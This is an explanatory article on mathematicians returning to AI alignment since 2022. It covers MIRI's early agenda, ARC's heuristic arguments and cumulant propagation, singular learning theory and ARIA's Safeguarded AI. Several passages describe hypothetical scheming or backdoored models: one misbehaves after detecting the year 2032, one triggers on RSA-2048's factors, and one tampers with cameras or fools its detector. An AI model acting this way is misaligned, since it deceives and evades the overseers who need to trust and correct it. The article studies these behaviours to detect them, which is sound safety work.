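# The return of mathematicians to AI alignment research since 2022: heuristic arguments, singular learning theory and guaranteed-safe AI

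## How alignment research moved from mathematics to engineering, and what a return would mean

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in untested situations. In the early 2010s, its few researchers worked mostly on logic, decision theory and philosophy. Around 2020, much of the field turned to experiments on language models, and employers began looking mainly for software engineers. Since 2022, three research programmes have again sought mathematicians. People in the field disagree about how significant this return is and how long it will last.

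### Networks, training and proof

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in May 2020, has 175 billion of them. The network takes an input, such as a piece of text, and applies layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear operations to produce an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next.

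Developers set a network's weights by training rather than by hand. They choose a loss, a single number that measures how bad the outputs are on some body of data, and adjust the weights to reduce it. For next-word prediction, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11.

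The method of adjustment is gradient descent. Write w for the list of all the weights and L(w) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many times on successive batches of data. The resulting weights do well on the training data, but the developers have no explanation of how the weights produce the network's behaviour, and no assurance about kinds of input that the data did not contain. Interpretability researchers try to supply the explanation by working out what a trained network's weights compute.

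A formal proof offers a different kind of assurance. Each statement in it follows from axioms or earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check every step. Take a program that should return the larger of two 64-bit whole numbers. There are 2^128 possible pairs, far too many to test, but a proof can cover them all with two cases, one where the first number is at least as large as the second and one where it is smaller. Somebody must first write down exactly what the program should do, however. This is easy for "return the larger number", but nobody knows how to do it for "do what the user meant".

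### When alignment was "mostly a math problem"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, was the centre of the early work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, then called "Friendly AI". By its own account, MIRI focused from 2013 on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealised reasoner should learn, decide and reason about itself.

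MIRI recruited accordingly. *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, a study list that MIRI staff and interns put together around January 2013, opens with a confession. The compiler admits to having once thought Friendly AI was a programming problem, when it was "mostly a math problem". The list sent newcomers to set theory, logic, model theory, computability and category theory (the mathematics of how structures compose). A colleague added in a comment that MIRI wanted great mathematicians at this stage rather than great programmers, even though most of the open problems were still philosophy not yet turned into mathematics. MIRI expected philosophy, mathematics and engineering to come in that order. Its *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, from November 2013, uses causation as the model. Philosophers argued about causation for centuries, Judea Pearl and others found a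 mathematical treatment in the 1990s, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave the fuller argument for starting with theory. It cites an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, had the task of making an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody had thought of that solution, and the algorithm could not have found it on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a more intelligent system would find even stranger solutions, so good behaviour in even extensive tests could not justify confidence about behaviour outside them.

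They also wanted an exact statement of the problem that the system should solve, and a reason to believe that this particular system solves it. Work on the statement could begin on paper, but the reason had to wait until smarter-than-human systems existed. They drew a comparison with chess, which Claude Shannon described in 1950 as a tree of possible moves to search. No machine can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it is hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work. The problems on their list were similarly preparatory. They included how an agent should model a world that contains it, what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove or refute, and how an agent can reason reliably about another agent more intelligent than itself.

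A working mathematician would have recognized little of this as research mathematics. It was closer to theoretical computer science, with an unusual amount of logic. If mathematicians once dominated alignment, they dominated a very small field. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a headcount of the field, recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015.

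As early as October 2013, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for this work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the conversation.

### How engineers became the scarce people

MIRI moved away from its own agenda in 2017, before the rest of the field had developed much of an alternative. It put its main effort into a new set of engineering-heavy, largely unpublished projects, which sought foundations for AI that did not rest on gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this push had "largely failed". He was referring to the 2017 projects, not the mathematics of 2014, and he did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying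 theory. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left.

The mathematicians gained nothing from this failure of the engineering-heavy projects. MIRI, the best-known employer of mathematicians in alignment, had stopped looking for more of them. It kept its agent foundations team the same size through 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it began shifting to communications and governance, having concluded that alignment research everywhere had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster (MIRI, 2024).

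Meanwhile, GPT-3 had given other researchers a model to experiment on. In *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), Andy Jones of Anthropic argued that some of the faults people feared in future systems might already be present in GPT-3, and if so, researchers could study them and try out remedies now. But such experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had worked on anything like it. Anthropic was short of engineers, and the other safety organisations Jones had spoken to felt they were too. He wrote that anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one should expect an interview. He also said that experiments should never be the entirety of the field.

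The 2014 case for theory rested on two premises. The first was that no system yet existed on which to do the practical work, an obstacle that GPT-3 largely removed. The second was that tests cannot settle how a system will behave in situations unlike the tests. GPT-3 did not weaken this second premise, and the newer programmes rely on it.

### Three programmes since 2022

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on heuristic arguments. These are structured estimates of what a network does that, unlike proofs, can be revised. In October 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus to pursue an agenda that the Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet had drawn from singular learning theory. This is Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many settings of the weights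 give the same behaviour. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, that funds mathematical tools for attaching checkable guarantees to what AI systems produce. David Dalrymple set out the programme in early 2024, and Nora Ammann now directs it.

In June 2026, Murfet, the founders of Timaeus, and members of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute launched Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory and experiments based on it.

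The mathematics in these programmes only partly overlaps with what MIRI asked for. MIRI's 2013 study list included category theory and program verification, and ARIA has funded both, although Soares and Fallenstein left program verification out of the 2014 agenda because an active community was already working on it. The list did not include algebraic geometry, on which singular learning theory depends, and it contained a disparaging remark about engineers who spend their degrees on continuous mathematics. If mathematicians are returning to alignment, many of them are not the ones who worked on it before.

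### What would count as a return

Here, demand for mathematicians means paid posts, grants and training places for which the main qualification is skill in mathematical research. A number theorist hired to write training code does not count. A post is an engineering post if a very good programmer with no research mathematics could get it, which is Jones's test in reverse.

Each part of that definition can grow without the others, and public enthusiasm, which is no part of it, can outrun them all.

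Jobs are the most direct evidence of a return, because an employer has committed to paying someone. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, although some will be engineers and operations people.

Grants can fund a lot of mathematics done by people outside the funder's staff. ARIA has one full-time researcher in the 2025 headcount, but the £59 million goes to outside teams.

The next generation of researchers depends on training places. Resolution does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship, and its founders concede that competing for the same experienced researchers as everyone else may reduce the openings for beginners. Senior posts could therefore increase sharply while junior posts become scarce.

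Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, advises the Alignment Project, a grant programme of the UK's AI Security Institute. In a statement on the institute's site, she calls the search for provable guarantees "fundamentally appropriate" to the problem. Her statement is useful evidence of what a theorist thinks, but expressing enthusiasm is much easier than creating a post, and the statement doesn't do the latter.

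"Mathematician" needs dividing up as well, since a specialist in one branch can seldom do the work of another.

| Training | What it studies | Where alignment research uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Abstract structures, such as the shapes that polynomial equations define | Singular learning theory; Murfet left a tenured post in this field |
| Theoretical computer science | What algorithms can do with limited time and memory | Heuristic arguments; debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can supervise them |
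| Statistics | What data allow one to infer | Singular learning theory, which is a theory of statistical models |
| Mathematical physics | Systems of very many interacting parts | Sudden changes in a network during training, which resemble phase transitions |
| Formal methods | Machine-checked proofs about software and hardware | ARIA's programme |

ARIA narrowed its applications to cybersecurity in 2026, which was good news for people in formal methods but made no difference to geometers.

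These shifts are hard to measure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 full-time workers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. It describes its figures for each organisation as intuitive guesses, informed by team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The count sorts organisations by research topic and does not record people's training, so using it to count mathematicians would miss those at large laboratories and include programmers at theory groups. Interviews with employers, such as the 23 held in late 2025 by MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, show what kinds of people organisations would like to hire, but the sample is small and organisations may not have vacancies for them. In a field that has doubled, the number of mathematicians can also rise while their proportion falls.

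### The answers on offer

The people building the new programmes have staked their careers on the return and believe it is real. Resolution's founders argue that theory might justify confidence in a superintelligent system before someone trains it, and that experiments at the AI companies are unlikely to. They also say that no large organisation for alignment theory existed before theirs, which lends some support to the view that this work is a niche. ARC, Timaeus and ARIA together account for 13 of the roughly 600 people in the 2025 count. Adding ARIA's outside teams and theorists elsewhere would be unlikely to bring the total to a large share of the field.

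Both waves of mathematical alignment research have relied on one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. It provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI listed for 2020. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant about twice the size of ARIA's whole budget for Safeguarded AI. A change in the funder's priorities would therefore affect many mathematicians at once.

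The remaining answer is that AI will soon do the mathematics itself. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the speed of AI progress led the agency to stop investing in specialised AI systems and focus on the mathematical toolkit, which it now intends for fleets of AI agents. Resolution's founders point to AI's 2026 refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and they are investing heavily in automated research. They still want human theorists because they think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and in June 2026 they judged the models well short of the best people at it.

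Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems in 2014 partly because they thought it unsafe to delegate them to an AI, because an AI with a motive to deceive its makers would be a bad assistant for preventing deception. A proof checker removes some of that worry, since it rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it cannot check whether the theorem is the one people needed.

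## The case for heuristic arguments: estimating what a network does without running it

Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned this warning into an estimation problem. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million inputs will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Once in use, the model may receive many billions of inputs, or the dangerous kind of input may become common. In a talk, *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC wants to calculate the probability of such behaviour from the network's weights, without waiting for an example of it.

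### Three conditions, each with probability one in a million

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. A catastrophe detector C reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. One process searches for a distribution D of inputs on which catastrophes are as likely as possible, while another adjusts the model M to make them as unlikely as possible. Both processes need the same number:

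p = E[C(M(x))], for inputs x drawn from D

The symbol E denotes an average, so p is the probability of a catastrophe. (A model smarter than its detector might also fool it, a problem that ARC treats separately.)

The obvious way to estimate p is to run the model on N random inputs and count the catastrophes. When p is far below 1/N, the count will almost always be zero, whether p is one in a hundred million or one in a trillion.

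Now suppose someone looks inside the detector and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Suppose also that the three conditions are independent of one another, and that each holds with probability one in a million. Then

p = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find this out. Estimating each of the three conditions separately takes about a million runs, or three million in total. The entire reduction, a factor of about 300 billion, comes from knowing how the detector and the model work.

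Everything depends on the independence, though. If the three conditions always occurred together, p would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

Real networks will not divide into parts this neatly. ARC imagines an explanation of a network in some formal language, perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, which an algorithm would use to calculate p. It does not expect a person to work out the network's structure, whereas most interpretability researchers want a partial explanation that a human can follow.

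### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have long made estimates of this kind. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to find the rules behind them. Their starting point is a default. If you have estimates for two quantities X and Y and know nothing about how they are related, assume

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

and revise the answer if you later notice a connection.

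Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. In 2022 nobody could prove that there are infinitely many. But a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many pairs.

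The same reasoning assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Taking even numbers into account corrects the error, and a similar correction applies to twin primes. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the twin-prime estimate by about 30%, but without a proof nobody can rule out another that changes it completely.

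Unlike extrapolating from many checked cases, a heuristic argument gives a reason why the answer should be what it is, unless some structure has escaped notice. Heuristic arguments also apply to computer programs. For example, SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function that produces 256 bits. If we treat its output bits as independent coin flips, the chance that at least one 256-bit input gives all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶), or about 63%, which nobody could find by trying inputs.

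Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could evaluate such arguments, as a proof checker evaluates proofs. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no result until it receives a valid proof, their "heuristic estimator" would always give a best guess and update it as new arguments came in. They listed six properties that a sensible estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, its estimates should be consistent with any proofs it is given, and irrelevant arguments should not change them.

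Simple estimators fail to meet these requirements. One example is an estimator that guesses the midpoint of whatever range anyone has proved. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to prove anything about. The midpoint estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B), so its estimates add up to 2, even though the four quantities always add up to 1. In 2022 the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

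### From "no coincidences" to the matching sampling principle

Heuristic estimates are useful for safety only if their failures have discoverable causes. The general idea is that if something happens in mathematics that looks wildly unlikely, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to make this precise for reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs looked random, each of these inputs would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so we should expect about 2ⁿ such cases, or about a million when n is 20. A circuit with none would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The paper's conjecture is, roughly, that any such circuit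 has some structure that a short argument can reveal.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts the general principle. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple heuristic reason for it.

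In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard. It asked for estimates at least as good as those from sampling, for the same computing time. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ. Running it on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle is that for every network architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every ε:

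1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), the time sampling would take.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)], the accuracy sampling would reach.
3. G is mechanistic.

As the Alignment Research Center points out, this version has a loophole. The explanation could simply state the answer. The final version therefore adds a second input c, the context, and requires accuracy on average over random contexts:

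E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

A short explanation can't include a separate answer for every c, so it must contain something that helps with all of them.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but roughly it means never assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a crude heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 runs give no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. This counterintuitive caution makes sense for the model that behaves well until 2032, because inputs from before then would not reveal how it behaves afterwards.

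ARC uses an example to explain why this method should keep up with sampling. Imagine a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.5 according to a simple argument, but 0.49 in fact. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 tries. If the difference is too large to be chance across all the inputs, there must be a reason for it. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself.

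If the estimator checks all 1,024 cases, it gets the exact average. If it could check only 512, it would do only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects such situations to be common, so in general it aims only to match sampling. It hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

The principle is also useful only if someone can find the explanation. A further version, which ARC calls "train and explain", requires a second algorithm that follows the training run and builds the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If building the explanation took as much computation as training, the total would double, which ARC would consider a small increase for the sake of safety.

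This conjecture is very bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

### Cumulant propagation, step by step

ARC's clearest result so far concerns networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, the plainest kind of neural network. It alternates multiplication by a grid of weights with a simple function φ applied to each number separately:

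M_θ(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽²⁾ φ(W⁽¹⁾x)) …)

The network has L hidden layers, each with n neurons (the width). In most of the experiments φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The researchers draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, then keep the weights fixed. The inputs are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to find the average output of this particular network over all its inputs.

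Each run of a sampler takes about n² multiplications per layer. The sampler needs 1/ε² runs, so for a fixed number of layers the total time is of order n²/ε².

Wu and colleagues push a description of the whole input distribution through the network, one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. The description consists of summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution and measure how far other distributions depart from its bell-curve shape. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and proceeds as follows.

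1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each multiplication by weights, an exact rule gives the new cumulants. A list of means m becomes Wm, and a table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Cumulants of order k need k copies of W.
3. At each application of φ, the algorithm needs an approximation. It writes φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to the normal distribution, and uses the first few terms to work out the cumulants of the result.
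4. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the answer.

The first layer is easy to do by hand. A neuron there adds up n independent inputs, each multiplied by a weight of variance 2/n, so its total has mean 0 and variance of about 2. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of the ReLU is σ/√(2π). Here σ = √2, which gives about 0.56 without any samples. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal or independent, which is why the method uses the higher cumulants.

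The approximation works for wide networks because the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, where n is the width, and the terms of the series in step 3 contain higher and higher powers of it. At width 256, 1/√n is 1/16 and its cube is 1/4,096, so the later terms quickly become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping terms there would ruin the estimate.

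Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately, by expanding the powers of φ as well as φ itself. When K is odd, they also track one extra number, a sum over the cumulants of the next order up. They found both adjustments through their theoretical analysis of the error. When they removed the adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width, as the analysis had predicted.

With both adjustments, the mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ. The basic algorithm takes time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. Storing the cumulants more compactly reduces this to n/ε². The proof covers polynomial functions φ, a fixed number of layers, and an average over random weights. For the faster version, ε² must also be of order 1/n² or smaller. The researchers think more work would extend the proof to functions such as the ReLU.

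Other researchers had already propagated means and covariances through networks, and Fischer and colleagues used this technique in 2022 to train small models on handwritten digits. In 2026, ARC extended the technique to cumulants of any order and analyzed its error for wide random networks.

### How well it works at width 256

Wu and colleagues also ran tests, because a result about very large n is not guaranteed to hold for any particular n. They treated the average of about 17 billion samples as the true value and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations each used. For ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

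The results for rare events matter more for safety. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the quantity to estimate a small probability. They gave their algorithm roughly as much compute as 5,695 samples would take. Once a probability falls below about 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing zero. At probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, the algorithm's relative error was still under 30%. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling could handle.

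The algorithm's main weakness is depth. Its advantage over sampling was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers and between tenfold and a hundredfold with four. With eight, it fell behind sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. If so, doubling the number of layers multiplies that limit by 16 when K is 4. They do not know how to match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the required accuracy is very high.

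Counting operations also makes the method look faster than it is. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling. A small share of the operations takes most of the time, and ARC made no serious attempt to speed them up. It has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms.

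Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, one can also train a network by gradient descent on the estimated loss, without showing it any examples. Wu and colleagues used this to make a network of width 8 imitate a random one of width 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Such "mechanistic training" is attractive because it could penalise a rare disaster that never occurs in the training data. The experiments show that analysing the weights can beat sampling, but they used random networks, which have no learned behaviour to explain.

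### Why trained networks are harder

ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, since all training starts from one. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of gradient descent, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their low-order cumulants contain nearly everything that matters. Training can make a particular high-order cumulant important, because it selects weights for their effect on the network's behavior. An algorithm that drops all cumulants above order K will miss it. ARC encountered this problem even in a network with one very wide hidden layer where only the final weights were trained. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on that case but not a full solution.

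Even small networks can be hard to explain completely. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC offers them as hard test cases for complete explanations. GPT-3 has more than a hundred million times as many parameters as the largest of them.

The proposed remedy is "advice", extra information about which deviations the estimator should track. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), Mike Winer, a joint first author on the MLP paper, guesses that advice will be some type of compression. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all the weights of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network. That description is short, but computing the weights from it takes an enormous amount of computing time. Useful advice might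 therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run.

Cryptography suggests that a network's finished weights may not be enough to find the advice. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble programs by a method called indistinguishability obfuscation. Given two programs of the same size that do the same thing, no efficient observer could tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. Winer therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms.

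This has practical consequences for AI companies. Matolcsi has asked what would happen if a company stopped training models from scratch and only refined an old one. ARC would have missed the start of the training, and he thought it might have to ask the company to begin again.

### Which parts have no method yet

Winer describes the whole plan in four steps: watch training for new structure, turn that structure into advice, use the advice to estimate the probability of catastrophe on realistic inputs, and train the model to lower that probability. He is frank about how much of this exists, and he speaks for himself, not for ARC.

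The estimators are the most advanced part. He writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it. He adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

The theory also doesn't yet cover real data. It assumes that inputs come from a distribution someone can write down, which nobody can do for what people type to a chatbot. Winer argues that researchers can learn about these inputs from samples and still analyze the model mechanistically. Gradient descent may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped inputs such as people's homework questions to fool anyone. By June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on the details of this approach.

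It had spent hardly more on what the AI should be aligned to. The plan needs a mathematically defined score for good behaviour, and Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

Another part, mechanistic anomaly detection, is optional. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault monitored by cameras. The researchers want to know whether the cameras show a diamond because it is there or because someone has tampered with them. The idea is to explain why the cameras show a diamond in a large set of trustworthy cases, then raise an alarm whenever they show one for a different reason. Winer says that nobody has turned this into a well-defined conjecture and that he cannot even begin to explain how it would work.

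### Matolcsi's objections and the replies

Matolcsi joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in October 2023 and left because he became very sceptical of its plans. He then wrote three critical posts. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends them to readers. His biggest fear about explaining networks concerns what he calls empirical regularities.

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completes "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history and can't be found by analyzing the weights, so an explanation of the network has to take this fact as given. But if the explanation may also take as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it explains nothing of interest to safety researchers. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given. He also feared that an automatic search for explanations would waste computation. A model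 might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned about gravity, and the search could spend its time working out the law of gravity while missing a deception by the model.

Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, answered that gradient descent already deals with a version of this problem. A network has to memorise some facts and derive others from general rules, without a programmer specifying which. With the right measure of quality, he argued, a search for explanations that ran alongside training could treat as basic only what the network treats as basic. This would exclude deceptive behaviour, which follows from the model's aims and reasoning. Another participant in the discussion objected that although gradient descent produces capable models, it doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming. The search for explanations would have to account for scheming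 reliably, even where that does nothing for the model's performance.

Hilton defended a smaller goal. He thought a formal theory of heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's larger plan failed. At first he thought ARC could deal with empirical regularities later. After more discussion he conceded that any realistic application to alignment would have to handle them, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

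Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, replied in 2026, after returning to run the organisation. By then ARC no longer accepted any fact about pure computation as inexplicable. If a chess program wins much less often after losing its queen, for example, an estimator should be able to derive this from the rules and the two players. ARC lets an estimator take only facts about the outside world as given, and prefers simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

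This answer is better than the one ARC had in 2025 because it specifies what kind of fact an explanation may assume, but it also commits ARC to explaining far more. Christiano accepts that it makes the agenda look much more ambitious. He says ARC must be able to explain networks in purely computational settings before it can test his approach to real data.

Matolcsi's second set of objections concerns rare events. In *Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025), he imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. Under the presumption of independence, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too. If the three properties always occurred together, the true probability would be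 25 million times higher. That correlation is a fact about people that the model's weights may not contain.

A scheming model could also choose a trigger that no test distribution would include. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but the people designing the tests don't know them. Any distribution they construct will give that input an astronomically small probability, so the training signal will be too weak to distinguish from noise. ARC agreed that it would need more sophisticated methods to handle such triggers, and Matolcsi did not know of any.

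The experiments available to him were also discouraging. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared two approaches on small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for the search. Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's ideas, fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and extends it to the rare case. Importance sampling did better. The 2026 results on random networks are much stronger, but they concern normally distributed inputs and untrained weights. They do not meet Matolcsi's challenge for language models, which is to estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a threat to kill the user.

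Matolcsi's main worry about anomaly detection is false alarms. In an example from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025), a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI guarding it shoots them down with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never appeared in the trustworthy cases, so an alarm strict enough to catch tampering might go off here too. A looser alarm might miss a scheming model that turns on its owners, because the model would still be acting to gain power in the long run, as it always had.

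ARC's proposed solution relied on the idea that half-finished tampering makes the cameras disagree. If you delete half of an honest guard's actions, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. If you delete half of a tamperer's actions, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi observes that this fails when the thief tampers with the cameras and the guard protects them. Experiments outside ARC give some support to his caution. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found that detectors did very well on some tasks, but that none was effective across all models and tasks.

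Matolcsi gives ARC's full plan about zero chance of succeeding, though he thinks the attempt may well produce a useful technique. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He is confident that good explanations of networks exist, but thinks finding them is less likely than not to be tractable. He argues for trying anyway because he guesses that existing alignment methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees no better single backup. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The two men's conclusions differ more than their probabilities do, because a small chance of a large reduction in risk can justify a small organisation.

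### The mathematics, and who can do it

The Alignment Research Center's recent problems look much more like ordinary research mathematics than those in the 2014 agenda. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) deals with three of them: the probability that a random point lies on the right side of each of k random planes, the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random grid of 0s and 1s, which is like a determinant without the minus signs.

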